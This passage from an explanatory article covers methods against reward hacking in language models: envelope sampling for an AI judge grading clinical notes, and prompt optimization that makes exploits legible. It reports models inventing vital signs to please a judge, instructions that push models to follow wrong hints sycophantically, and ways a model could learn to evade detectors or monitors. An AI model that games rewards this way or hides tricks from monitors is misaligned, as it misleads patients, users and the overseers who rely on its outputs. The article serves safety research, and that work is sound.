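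A second experiment did require the corrections to carry over. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge rewarded it for complete notes. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The model invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, and the judge gave the note full marks. Another AI model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes.

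When the eight notes came from the starting model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after 128 training updates. When they came from envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%. The experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra in place of the expert physicians, so it doesn't show how well human labels would work.

Much of the benefit may come from labeling what the trial model produces, without the additional selection. After 64 updates, this simpler method left 1 severely fabricated note out of 192, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for labeling the starting model's outputs. In the sycophancy test, its error rate was 4.8% with 256 labels. Envelope sampling had a large advantage only in a simulation where the judge overrated several bad outputs by very different amounts. There, the trial model mostly produced the most overrated output, so the labels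 missed the others.

Both methods depend on correct labels, and an expert who also believes an invented reading will only confirm the judge's mistake.

### Reading the exploit in a prompt

Labels correct only the mistakes that someone recognizes, and reinforcement learning stores what the model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, suggest optimizing the model's written instructions for the same reward. If a trick raises the reward, the instructions should come to describe it.

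They used an existing method, GEPA, in which one model attempts a batch of tasks under a set of instructions. A second, stronger model reads the instructions, the attempts and their rewards, then proposes revised instructions. If these score better on the same batch, GEPA tests them on other tasks and adds them to a pool of candidates for further revision.

One of the three settings resembles the earlier experiments with susceptible users. Each user asks about a delusional idea, such as whether streetlights are watching them, and notes from past conversations show whether they trust AI or are skeptical of it. The reward favors agreeing with trusting users and giving skeptical users a sensible answer. In another setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favors following the hint. The third setting rewards a model for not mentioning flaws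 in its own work.

In all three settings, optimized instructions that often led to reward hacking described the trick more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. One set of instructions for the hinted questions told the model to "prioritize user alignment above objective truth" and to search for any sign of a preferred answer. The model then followed wrong hints 96% of the time, with a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.38.

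The researchers used AI judges to determine whether instructions or reasoning described a trick. The judges agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

Developers can also edit instructions, which they can't do with a model's weights. When an AI editor that had been told which trick to look for removed the passages describing it, hacking fell and true reward rose, though proxy reward dropped. In long instructions, the important rule can be hard to find among useless ones, so the researchers also had a model cut passages that added little reward. The instructions for following the user's hints shrank from 1,158 to 335 characters, while their proxy reward fell only to 0.79.

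In most of these experiments, the researchers asked the second model to look for exploits, because the models they tried seemed reluctant to suggest any. Their results suggest that even without this request, optimized instructions are easier to monitor than written reasoning. They also showed the second model examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which helps turn what the trained model has learned into readable instructions.

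The method can miss exploits in several ways:

- In two of the three settings, no instructions fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, so training may find tricks that the instructions don't contain.
- If a model already misbehaves without being told to, the optimized instructions have no need to mention it. An early version of the third setting failed for this reason.
- In rare cases, instructions caused reward hacking indirectly, without describing it.

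Biddulph and Carroll used only one model to follow the instructions, and tested only tricks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. But sycophancy is often that simple, and reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many attempts as their method. A developer could use the method before training to find and fix weaknesses in the reward.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
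|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Real outcomes, or a world model that predicts them well | Harm appears too late, or the conversation changes the rater's standards |
| Path-specific objective | A model of how the person would have developed without the influence | The model is wrong, or harm occurs as a side effect |
| KL penalty | A starting model that already behaves well | Small changes can go in the wrong direction |
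| Envelope sampling | Correct labels on selected outputs | The labelers make the same mistake as the judge |
| Prompt optimization | A reader who recognizes a bad strategy | The instructions don't reveal the exploit |

Hindsight feedback, envelope sampling and prover-verifier games all depend on ground truth. Prover-verifier games need an answer key. Envelope sampling may need the truth in only a few well-chosen cases, so it suits work that an expert can check slowly but not at scale. Hindsight feedback suits tasks where the facts emerge on their own.

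Path-specific objectives and belief-aware reward learning require a model of the person. Such a model can help when nobody knows the right answer, but its mistakes are hard to notice. For example, if developers wrongly assume that a user's tastes would have become more extreme even without the recommender, it can earn rewards for serving those tastes.

The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived depends on a detector, which a model can learn to evade. Similarly, if developers keep revising optimized instructions until the monitor that reads them flags nothing, they may end up with wording that hides the trick. The monitor is more trustworthy if developers use it to find and fix flaws in the reward and don't reward the model for passing its checks.
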